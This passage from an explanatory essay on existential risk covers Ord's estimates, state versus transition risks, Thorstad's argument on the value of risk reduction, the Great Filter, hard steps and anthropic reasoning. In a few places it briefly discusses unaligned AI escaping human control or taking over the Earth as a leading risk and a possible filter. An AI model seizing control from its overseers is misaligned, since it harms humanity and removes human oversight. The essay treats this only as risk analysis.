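Ord is far more hopeful than that. In *The Precipice* he gives about a one in two chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to the best future open to it. He gives a five in six chance of getting through this century, so he must put the chance of getting through all later ones at 60% or more. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of getting through just the next three would already be below 60%, so his two estimates are consistent only if the risk falls. If it started at 1 in 6 and fell by a quarter every century, for example, humanity would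 have roughly a 50% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

The estimated risk can also fall without the world becoming any safer. In an example adapted from one that Ord discussed with Wiblin and colleagues, the true risk per century is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be 50%, 2% or one in a million. The average for this century is about 17%, or 1 in 6, the same as Ord's total. But the chance of surviving ten centuries is 61%, almost four times what it would be if the risk were known to be 1 in 6 every century. Most of the danger comes from the 50% possibility, and people who had survived ten centuries could almost rule it out.

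### State risk and transition risk

A threat's share of total risk changes over time in a way that depends on whether it is a state risk or a transition risk. A state risk builds up for as long as some condition lasts, like the danger of living beside an active volcano. A transition risk arises once, while humanity goes through a change, like the danger of crossing a rope bridge.

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars are state risks. Nuclear war is also a state risk for as long as countries keep large arsenals, and engineered pandemics are one for as long as people can make pathogens faster than others can defend against them. The first atomic bomb test was a pure transition risk, because the worry that it might ignite the atmosphere ended once the test was over.

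Ord treats AI mainly as a one-time transition, with a 20% chance that people lose control when they create something more intelligent than humanity. But some of the danger may last longer. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which Ord also mentions deliberate misuse of powerful systems and a gradual increase in AI's share of power, both of which could happen long after the first such system arrived.

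Climate change doesn't fit neatly into either type, because people cause it by burning fuel but cannot quickly reverse it. Unforeseen threats are even harder to classify. Each dangerous invention may bring its own transition, but if people keep making such inventions at a steady rate, the combined risk accumulates over time as a state risk does.

Waiting prolongs exposure to a state risk, but it may give people time to prepare for a transition. Suppose that safe superhuman AI would put an end to nuclear war and pandemics. Ord's estimates for these risks add up to about 3.4 percentage points per century, or a third of a point per decade. Delaying such AI by ten years would then be worthwhile if it lowered the 20% chance of losing control by more than a third of a point. That is a small improvement for ten years of work, but the delay would achieve nothing if nobody used the time to prepare.

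### One, three and ten centuries

The table below starts from Ord's estimates for this century and uses illustrative assumptions about later ones. Each figure is the chance that the threat would cause an existential catastrophe if no other threat did so first. The table leaves out Ord's rows for other environmental damage and other human-made risks because they combine threats that would change in different ways.

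| Threat | Assumption about later centuries | 1 century | 3 centuries | 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | A 50% chance of arriving in each century until it does, then a single 20% risk | 10% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Engineered pandemics | Risk halves every century | 3.3% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Unforeseen threats | Risk stays the same | 3.3% | 9.7% | 28.8% |
| Nuclear war | Risk halves every century | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.2% |
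| Climate change | Risk is twice as high in the second and third centuries, then ends | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Natural hazards | Risk stays the same | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

AI ranks first over one century and over three, but its risk comes mostly early and can never exceed 20%. Over ten centuries, threats that nobody has yet thought of rank above it. Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, suggested that over a million years these unknown threats would probably be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, and Ord agreed that this could be right.

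Climate change rises above nuclear war in the ranking because its effects are slow. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves, for example, is projected to cause 9–13°C of warming by 2300. However, Ord dates a catastrophe to when it becomes unavoidable, so his 1 in 1,000 estimate already includes any later collapse that this century's emissions make certain. The figures for later centuries should therefore be lower than those in the table.

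Natural hazards gain more slowly. They start at a tenth of the risk from nuclear war, reach half of it after ten centuries and overtake it after about 20. They would take about 2,200 centuries to overtake AI. They still limit how long humanity can expect to last. At Ord's rate of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have only a 50% chance of surviving another 690,000 years, even if it eliminated every human-made risk. Lasting much longer would require technology that protects against natural hazards too.

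The ranking depends heavily on the halving assumption. If the risk from engineered pandemics stayed at 1 in 30 per century, it would also total 28.8% over ten centuries, and AI would rank third. Few risks stay constant for even a decade. Ord thought the risks from nuclear war and climate change had changed in the five years or so before his 2024 talk.

Under the assumptions in the table, humanity has a 53% chance of surviving all six threats for ten centuries. That is close to Ord's one in two, but his estimate covers the whole future. After twenty centuries the figure drops to 38%, almost entirely because of unforeseen threats. So besides reducing the known dangers, people would have to get better at spotting and controlling dangers that come with new inventions. Ord thinks there is a decent chance they will begin to do so within the next hundred years.

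### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. The name comes from Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many worlds discover science and quickly gain the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they may do and pass safely through the time of perils, while others perish. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit made the related claim that the present is the hinge of history, a time with exceptional influence over everything that follows. Ord calls the period the Precipice. He expects it to last a handful of centuries at most, because humanity could not survive a risk of 1 in 6 per century for much longer.

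The hypothesis is that the risk is high now but will soon be very low. The philosopher William MacAskill doubts the first part and puts this century's existential risk below 1%. One of his arguments is that humanity might last a million centuries, so before looking at any evidence, one might give this century only a one in a million chance of being the most important. It would take very strong evidence to overcome such a low starting probability.

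Ord replied that extinction can happen only once. If it happens early, no later century can decide humanity's fate, so early centuries should get more of the probability. By his estimate, about 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, which suggests a starting probability nearer to 1 in 20. Even someone who gave his reasoning a 10% chance of being right would start from about 1 in 200. He admits that the same reasoning, applied to the past, awkwardly implies that the most important time is almost certainly over. The conclusion depends heavily on the starting assumption, and neither side has a decisive argument for its own.

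### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of existential risk usually weakens the case that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Many people who think the risk is high also think that reducing it is astronomically valuable, and they treat the first belief as support for the second.

He begins with a simple model that Ord had used too. Every century of human life has the same value, v. The risk of catastrophe, r, is the same in every century, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

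v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

If the risk is 20% per century, halving it for this century only saves humanity in 10% of cases. Each time, it saves an average of five centuries, counting the present one, so the expected gain is half a century. If the risk is 2% per century, halving it saves humanity in only 1% of cases but saves an average of 50 centuries, so the expected gain is again half a century. In general, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv, where v is the value of one century, whatever the risk was. Removing a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. One point is worth a twentieth of a century at 20% and half a century at 2%.

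Even under more optimistic assumptions, reducing risk is not very valuable if the risk is high. *High risk, low reward* considers an action that cuts the risk by a tenth in every century. At a risk of 20% per century, this action is worth only five-ninths of the value of one century. In another version of the model, the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, so the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly 50,000 times if it is 0.2%.

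The result changes if the high risk lasts for only N centuries and then drops to a lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and is always less than v. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth

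0.1 × 0.36v + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v ≈ 16v

That is 160 times the 0.1v it is worth in the simple model. The value falls to 2.8v if the danger lasts ten centuries, and the advantage over the simple model disappears if it lasts fifty. If the danger lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the value is only 1.6v.

Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, they have a 64% chance of surviving, and they should do a great deal to improve their odds because a long life may follow. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

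Even on the simple model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as ten years of everything that makes life valuable for everyone on Earth. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that on this model reducing existential risk is important but not overwhelmingly so, and Thorstad agrees that it could be quite valuable. They disagree about whether it is so much more valuable than, say, reducing poverty that it should nearly always come first. The answer depends on whether the risk will fall far enough and soon enough.

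### What could make the risk fall

**Settling space.** Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to become spacefaring to stay alive. Settling a second planet would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of Ord's total risk estimate, and settlements would help less against the larger risks. *High risk, low reward* asks whether a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI system that had taken control of the Earth. A pathogen might be easier to keep out, since the journey of several months would act as a quarantine, but somebody could also release it there deliberately. Settlements many light years apart would have years of warning, but building them would take many millennia, too long for a time of perils that lasts a few centuries.

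**Wiser institutions.** Sagan and Ord blame the danger on power that has grown faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that wisdom can catch up. He notes that concern for the environment became part of ordinary morality within a generation, and that nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister within ten years of the movement's start. Koehler was less encouraged, because climate change and factory farming have got worse even though more people care about them. The response to Covid-19 also gave little support to Ord's hope. He said in 2024 that countries united against the virus for only a few months and that the health agencies he had admired fell short.

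Better cooperation could correct a failure of incentives. Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so when its government lowers a global risk, only about 1% of the benefit to people alive today goes to people in Britain. Thorstad replies that the largest countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them would make the problem at most 20 times more important to their governments, while the pessimist needs the risk to fall by much more than that. But this compares how much governments care about a risk with how far the risk falls. A government that cares 20 times as much might halve the risk or cut it a thousandfold, depending on what can be done. Thorstad's stronger objection is that nobody has explained how wiser institutions would bring the risk so low.

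**Economic growth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that economic growth could end existential risk. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his economic model, consumption raises the risk and safety work lowers it. Under a range of conditions, the risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero if society divides its resources optimally between the two.

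Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main objections. First, the largest risks in catalogues like Ord's come from new technology, not from consumption, and the safety work also depends on new technology. Second, real societies don't divide their resources in the best way, because each country would prefer others to pay for global safety and politicians rarely look beyond the next election.

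Some technologies protect people without creating new dangers. Ord gives the examples of pathogen sequencing and cleaner indoor air, where he thinks research systematically helps defenders more than attackers. But he is wary of developing asteroid deflection, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it.

Transition risks would end without any of these changes. If humanity came safely through the transition to advanced AI, most of the AI risk, the largest in Ord's table, would disappear. By his figures, the remaining threats would still carry a risk of about 8.7% per century. If the risk fell from 1 in 6 to that level after one century and then stayed there, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth only about a fifth of a century. Such a cut would be astronomically valuable only if the risks from engineered pandemics and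 unforeseen threats also fell to a very low level. *High risk, low reward* leaves aside the possibility that AI itself would lower them, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk.

### Acting without knowing whether the risk will fall

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows at most that nobody has given a good reason to expect a steep fall in risk. Even a modest chance of such a fall can give reducing risk now a high expected value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk will stay at 20% per century for two centuries and then drop to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v in the first case and 0.1v in the second. The expected value is about 16v, nearly all of it from the less likely case.

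*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years, because so much is uncertain, including how people will respond to the risks. If he is right, the case for reducing existential risk does not depend on tiny probabilities. A 20% risk every century would make surviving that long practically impossible, so anyone who accepts Beckstead's view must give some weight to the possibility that the risk will become much lower.

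However, uncertainty about the level of a constant risk does not make reducing it enormously valuable. In the earlier example with three possible risks, the expected length of the future is more than 300,000 centuries, but nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the risk is one in a million, in which case there is almost no risk to reduce this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 0.1v in all three cases, and therefore on average. The value becomes enormous only if the risk is high now and low later in the same future.

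*Extinction risk and longtermism* also questions whether the present risk is high. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, or about 10% per century, and another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this was at least ten times too high. At a constant risk of 1% per century, each percentage point removed would be roughly ten times as valuable as at Stern's rate. People who accept Ord's 1 in 6 can't use this reply, because it rejects estimates as high as his. They need to assume some chance that the risk will fall steeply, and the size of that chance is a judgement with no more evidence behind it than the top rows of Ord's table.

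## The Great Filter argument and the evidence for it

If other civilisations had survived their own dangerous periods and spread through space, we might be able to see them. Astronomers have found none. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argued that this absence is evidence about humanity's future, because whatever stopped the others may still lie ahead of us.

### The argument step by step

Robin Hanson, an economist, starts from the number of stars. The observable universe contains about 10²² of them, and some have planets billions of years older than Earth. Before a star system can produce a civilisation that spreads visibly through space, it has to pass through a series of steps. Hanson lists nine:

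1. the right kind of star system
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. a civilisation like ours today
9. an explosion of colonisation

He does not claim that the list is complete. If each p is the probability of a step once the earlier ones have happened, then

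expected number of expanding civilisations = number of stars × p₁ × p₂ × … × p₉

We see no such civilisation, so the product of the nine probabilities must be extremely small.

Suppose that one star in a hundred has a suitable planet, which makes 10²⁰ planets. If each had a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of getting through the other eight steps, we should expect 100 expanding civilisations, and the chance of none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. An empty sky is unsurprising only if the chance per planet is around 1 in 10²⁰ or lower. If the eight steps were equally difficult, each would have a probability of about 1 in 300, but a single step could account for nearly all of the improbability.

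Biologists have plausible explanations for the steps up to the present, and technological optimists have a plausible story about the last one, but Hanson concludes that somebody must be wrong. An early filter is one whose improbable steps lie mostly before humanity's present stage. If they lie mostly after it, the filter is late and humanity will almost certainly fail to spread through space.

Even if almost all of the filter is behind us, humanity can still be in great danger. In one illustration, Hanson assumes nine difficult biological steps, a 1% chance that a star can support them, and a 1% chance that humanity will avoid destroying itself or permanently banning colonisation. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, give each biological step a 1% chance as well. The eleven factors multiply to 10⁻²², or about one expanding civilisation among all the stars. Humanity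 has already passed ten of the eleven, but it still has a 99% chance of failing the last one.

### Would civilisations spread, and would we notice?

The argument assumes that at least some advanced civilisations would expand, since life on Earth has spread to every place that can support it and most of the resources a civilisation might want are in space. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, imagines probes that land on a planet or asteroid, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies on. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. One expanding civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy, even if no others expanded.

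Hanson adds that groups that expand will come to outnumber those that don't. A whole civilisation would stay at home only if something like a strong world government stopped every group from leaving.

Wilman and colleagues describe a theory that civilisations that grow exponentially overextend themselves and collapse, so only slow-growing ones last. Slow growth alone would not explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Even probes that spread a thousand times more slowly than Bostrom's would need only about two billion years to spread across the galaxy, which is about ten billion years old. The theory would explain the absence only if nearly every civilisation stopped expanding altogether.

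Civilizations might all fail to spread beyond their own star systems because travel between the stars is effectively impossible. Humanity could then live in the solar system for a very long time, so a late filter does not have to be extinction. Whether such a future would count as an existential catastrophe depends on the disputed idea of lost potential.

The argument also assumes that we would notice an expanding civilisation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none where a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, but this doesn't rule out civilisations that use less. According to Wilman and colleagues, some critics reject the whole argument because the search for aliens has barely begun. That is a good objection to the claim that the lack of radio signals proves we are alone. But Hanson relies on the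 fact that no aliens have colonised the Earth or taken Jupiter apart, which is easier to check.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises the harder objection that machines might spread in ways that are difficult to see from a distance, so a lack of galaxy-sized engineering "does not rule out quiet machine expansion". The paper recommends looking for faint traces of technology and for alien artefacts, which others have proposed searching for on the Moon. Quiet expansion would explain the silence only if nearly every expanding civilisation were quiet, since even one loud civilisation could be detected.

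### What silence does to the probabilities

To see how much the silence should change someone's beliefs, suppose that before looking at the sky they give a 30% chance to an early filter, 10% to a late one and 60% to no filter, in which case expanding civilisations are common. Either filter would make silence certain. Without a filter, there is still a 1 in 100 chance of silence, perhaps because the aliens are hard to see.

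| | Before | Chance of silence | Before × chance of silence | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 30% | 100% | 0.300 | 74% |
| Late filter | 10% | 100% | 0.100 | 25% |
| No filter | 60% | 1% | 0.006 | 1% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.406. Silence makes the late filter about two and a half times as likely as before, which is bad news. Because it raises the probability of the early filter by the same factor, silence is evidence that a filter exists but doesn't help locate it, and the early filter remains three times as likely as the late one.

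The probabilities shift less for someone who thinks quiet expansion is plausible. If the chance of silence without a filter were 1 in 5, the three probabilities would become 58%, 19% and 23%.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

To tell an early filter from a late one, we need evidence about how difficult the past steps were. Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be completely lifeless. If life had begun independently on two planets in the same solar system, it would have to begin easily, so its origin could not be the filter. Fossils of more complex organisms would rule out more of the early steps as the filter.

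Life on Earth is not the same kind of evidence, because observers always find themselves on a planet where life arose, however rare life may be.

In the example, suppose that half of the early filter's probability rests on the origin of life. Finding life on Mars that arose independently would eliminate that half and raise the probability of a late filter from 25% to 39%. Finding a complex fossil that eliminated nine-tenths of the early filter's probability would raise the probability of a late filter to about 74%.

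In September 2025 NASA announced that a rock sample its Perseverance rover had collected in Jezero crater the year before contained "potential biosignatures", features that might have a biological origin but need more study. The Planetary Society's *A biosignature on Mars?* reports that the mission's scientists found no particularly strong evidence for any of the non-biological explanations. Eos' *Perseverance Spots Organic Matter on Mars* reports that the rover also detected large carbon-based molecules in the same rock, but these can form with or without life. The Planetary Society also notes that in 1996 NASA scientists announced apparent fossils in a Martian meteorite, for which researchers later found a better, non-biological explanation.

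The Jezero rock is therefore possible but unconfirmed evidence of past life. Even confirmation would not be enough for Bostrom's argument, which requires life to have begun separately on Mars and Earth. Hanson points out that if life began on one planet and spread to the other, we would learn little about how easily it begins.

Hanson thinks that radio signals from aliens would also be bad news, and worse the closer their source. Wilman and colleagues say that abundant traces of alien technology would be good news, because they would suggest an early filter. The two views are compatible if they concern different kinds of evidence. Signals from many civilisations at our stage would mean that reaching this stage is easy and getting further is hard, whereas traces of technology that had lasted for millions of years would mean that some civilisations do get further.

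### How uncertain is the origin of life?

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the silence should not have been surprising. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets where life begins and how long a civilisation stays detectable. They tend to enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

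A toy model shows how using only average values can understate the chance of an empty galaxy. In the model, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at a star, and each could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor has its average value of 0.1, the chance is 1 in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and an empty one is practically impossible. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes very low together.

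The real uncertainty is much larger, because nobody knows which chemical process started life, how much suitable material it needed or how fast it worked. Sandberg and colleagues think that the possible rates span at least 200 orders of magnitude. With a wide range for this rate, they get an average of 27 million civilisations per galaxy but a median of only 0.32. Before they account for any observations, the model gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If they then take into account that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, the figures rise to 99.6% and 85%. The lack of signals from nearby stars raises them by only a few points.

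The lack of settlement lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of about 10³⁷ but barely changes the estimate of how long civilisations last. The first estimate falls much further because people know least about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

Probability theory also limits how alarming the silence can be. Evidence can multiply the probability of an explanation by at most one divided by the probability assigned to that evidence beforehand. For someone who already thought there was a 38% chance that the universe was empty, the silence can multiply the probability of a late filter by at most 2.6.

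The width of the range for the origin of life is a judgement, but large changes to it do not alter the conclusion. The conclusion could fail if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that a civilisation becomes detectable turned out to be just as uncertain as those steps. An experiment that quickly produced life from simple chemicals would somewhat narrow the uncertainty about the past steps, and so make the silence more worrying.

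### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution may also show whether the past steps were improbable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans had appeared fairly late in the Sun's life. On present estimates, Earth is 4.6 billion years old and will stay habitable for only about another billion. If intelligent life usually evolved quickly, Carter argued, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will rarely evolve, and on the few planets where it does, it will tend to appear late.

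Carter attributed the delay to hard steps. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines these as steps "against the odds within the allowed time". If each of n steps takes an average time a, the chance of finishing them all in a much shorter time T is about

(T/a)ⁿ / n!

Hanson illustrates the model with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The table gives the usual time for each lock and the average time on the rare occasions when all five open within the hour.

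| Lock | Usual time (hours) | Time when all five open (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

Suppose people have to pick a series of hard locks before a deadline, and the fifth lock is ten times harder than the fourth. Those who succeed will, on average, have spent no longer on the fifth than on the fourth, because anyone who spent much longer would probably have run out of time. Similarly, how long a hard step towards intelligent life took on Earth does not show how hard it was.

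Life could have appeared early on Earth even if its origin was very improbable, which weakens a common argument about the Great Filter. Wilman and colleagues suggest that the origin of life may be an unlikely filter because life appeared soon after Earth became habitable. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) puts the delay at about 400 million years, within a habitable period of about 5.4 billion, and uses at least six hard steps as a middle estimate. On a planet that completed six such steps, each would take about 770 million years on average, and the first would take 400 million years or less about 37% of the time, however improbable it was.

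The formula also corrects the calculation with eleven factors of 1%. Hanson's nine biological steps would each take 30 billion years on average, but all nine must happen within about 2.7 billion years. Their combined probability is about 10⁻¹⁵, a thousand times higher than nine factors of 1% would give, because a planet can divide the time among the steps in many ways. Average times of about 65 billion years would bring the total for all eleven factors back to 10⁻²².

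Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. People think these steps were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace, or the first to succeed may have kept later ones from getting established.

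One example is an amoeba that independently acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria around 100 million years ago. Biologists had widely thought that this had happened only once, in an ancestor of plants and algae. Only three species of the newer lineage are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them.

Humans may have appeared late because Earth could not support them earlier. Mills and colleagues estimate that people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably reach this until about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived here for only the last 9% of Earth's history.

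Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. The rise of oxygen may have been very unlikely, in which case the hard step was geological rather than biological and the filter could still be early. Telescopes may help settle this, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets if none of the steps was hard.

They also say that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, but Hanson's basic argument requires only that the probabilities of all the steps multiply to a tiny number. If the past steps were easy, silence is harder to explain without a late filter. In the example, moving 20 of the early filter's initial 30 percentage points to "no filter" would raise the late filter's final probability from 25% to 48%.

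### Expanding civilisations that have not reached us yet

Silence is also possible in a universe where many civilisations expand. Hanson and colleagues model what they call "grabby" aliens, which spread at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and keep new civilisations from arising there. The model has only three parameters:

- The number of hard steps determines how quickly such civilisations become more common over time.
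- Their overall rate of appearance follows from assuming that humanity's date is typical of when they begin.
- Their speed of expansion has to be a large fraction of the speed of light, because otherwise we would probably see some of them.

Light from a slowly expanding civilisation would reach us long before its colonists did. If the colonists travel almost as fast as their light, they arrive soon after it does, so most civilisations at our stage will see nothing. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby aliens already control 40–50% of the universe and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

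They offer the model as an explanation for why humanity appeared so early. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, and life is far more likely to complete the hard steps when it has more time. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years. Grabby aliens would explain our early arrival because they would eventually fill the universe, and civilisations like ours can appear only before that happens.

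The model still implies a large filter. Each grabby civilisation would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, there would be one expanding civilisation for every 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁸ stars. That filter is thousands to a million times weaker than one passed by only 1 in 10²² stars.

How much of the Great Filter lies ahead of us depends on the share of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand. Hanson and colleagues calculate that this share would have to be below about 1 in 10,000 for even one other civilisation at our stage to have existed in our galaxy. Detecting one would therefore suggest that our own chance of expanding is roughly that low or lower. If the share is much higher, we are probably the only civilisation the galaxy has had, and most of the filter is behind us.

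If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, humanity's early appearance is less puzzling and the case for the model is weaker. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* questions the assumption that expansion would be visible. If that assumption is wrong, the empty sky is much weaker evidence about how fast aliens spread or whether they are already nearby.

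### Evidence from our own existence

In 2010 Katja Grace argued that our existence is strong evidence for a late filter. She relied on the self-indication assumption, which gives each possible world extra weight in proportion to the number of observers it contains. Suppose a fair coin determines whether one person is created (tails) or two (heads). Under this assumption, someone who knows only this and that they exist should think heads twice as likely as tails.

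Far more civilisations reach our stage if the filter is late than if it is early. In the earlier example, suppose one civilisation reaches our stage if the filter is early, and a million do if it is late or absent. Multiplying the weights by these numbers gives a late filter 94%, no filter 6% and an early filter about 1 in 350,000.

The same reasoning also favours a universe full of unnoticed aliens, since it would also contain many civilisations at our stage. If there were a 1 in 5 chance of seeing no aliens even without a filter, the probability of a late filter would be 45% and that of no filter 55%. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption therefore has to judge how plausible it is that civilisations expand without our noticing before concluding that humanity is doomed.

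Bostrom's best-known objection to the assumption is the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally well supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they can do an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the one with more observers is almost certainly true. Grace argues against an early filter in much the same way, without any evidence about how life began. Defenders of the assumption reply that rejecting it also has strange results.

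Under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of their reference class of observers in the actual world. A world gets no extra weight just for having more observers, so heads and tails stay equally likely. If the reference class contains only civilisations at our stage, the example's results remain 74%, 25% and 1%.

A wider reference class that includes everyone who will ever live brings back much of the pessimism. If the filter is early, humanity may well fill many galaxies, and almost everyone will live after the expansion begins. Finding ourselves living before it would then be a remarkable coincidence, which a late filter would avoid. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which Leslie used to argue that humanity's future is probably short. The self-indication assumption exactly cancels the original doomsday argument, which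 is one reason some philosophers accept it.

Researchers don't agree on how to choose the reference class. The self-sampling assumption can also make people absurdly confident about the future. In another of Bostrom's examples, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. They conclude that they will almost certainly remain childless, because otherwise they would be extraordinarily early humans.

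Someone who gave equal credence to the self-indication assumption and the narrow version of the self-sampling assumption would assign a probability of about 59% to a late filter in the example. Finding independent life on Mars raised that probability only from 25% to 39%, so the choice of how to count observers can change the estimate more than a major discovery in biology.

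## Testing catalogued threats as a filter still ahead

To explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations, a late filter would have to destroy virtually every advanced civilisation, whatever its biology, politics or luck. Bostrom warned in 2008 that a significant chance of destroying humanity is not enough to make a threat a candidate for such a filter.

### Four tests for an entry

To make up most of a late filter, a threat has to:

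- strike nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage
- strike before the civilisation spreads visibly through space
- end or halt the civilisation for good
- leave nothing else spreading visibly in its place

"For good" is stricter here than in Ord's definition. Bostrom points out that a civilisation could collapse and rebuild a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Even human extinction may not meet this standard, because other primates or mammals might then evolve human-level intelligence. Hanson suggested in a 2010 blog post that this step was probably not very hard, because our intelligence appeared soon after brains of our size did. Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, which leaves time for several more attempts.

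The table applies the tests to Ord's rows and divides the row for other human-made risks into its main parts. Most of the answers are judgements.

| Entry | Strikes nearly all? | Before they spread? | For good? | Nothing visible spreads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | No | Rarely | Doubtful | Yes |
| Supervolcanic eruption | No | Rarely | Doubtful | Yes |
| Stellar explosion | No | Rarely | Doubtful | Yes |
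| Nuclear war | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Climate change | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Other environmental damage | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Engineered pandemics | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Unaligned AI | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
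| Other: permanent dystopia | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Other: nanotechnology | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Only if it spreads slowly |
| Other: physics experiments | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the damage stays local |

Natural hazards fail as a filter still ahead because some civilisations would escape them by luck. If a civilisation needs 10,000 years to begin settling other stars and faces Ord's estimate of natural existential risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, it has a 99% chance of surviving that long.

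Nuclear war and climate change depend on local circumstances. Some planets might have little uranium or coal, and some civilisations might have a single government and no rival to fight. Hanson notes that, to act as a filter, a war would probably have to come before a civilisation had settled its own solar system, and an ecological collapse before it had replaced its biology with machines. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids such disasters.

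Engineered pandemics are a better candidate, because any civilisation that understands its own biology could presumably make pathogens. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) claims they could be a filter of the full size. In one example, a million people can release a civilisation-ending pathogen, and each has a one in a billion chance per year of doing so. Half of all civilisations then stop communicating within about 700 years, and after 56,000 years only one in 10²⁴ is still communicating.

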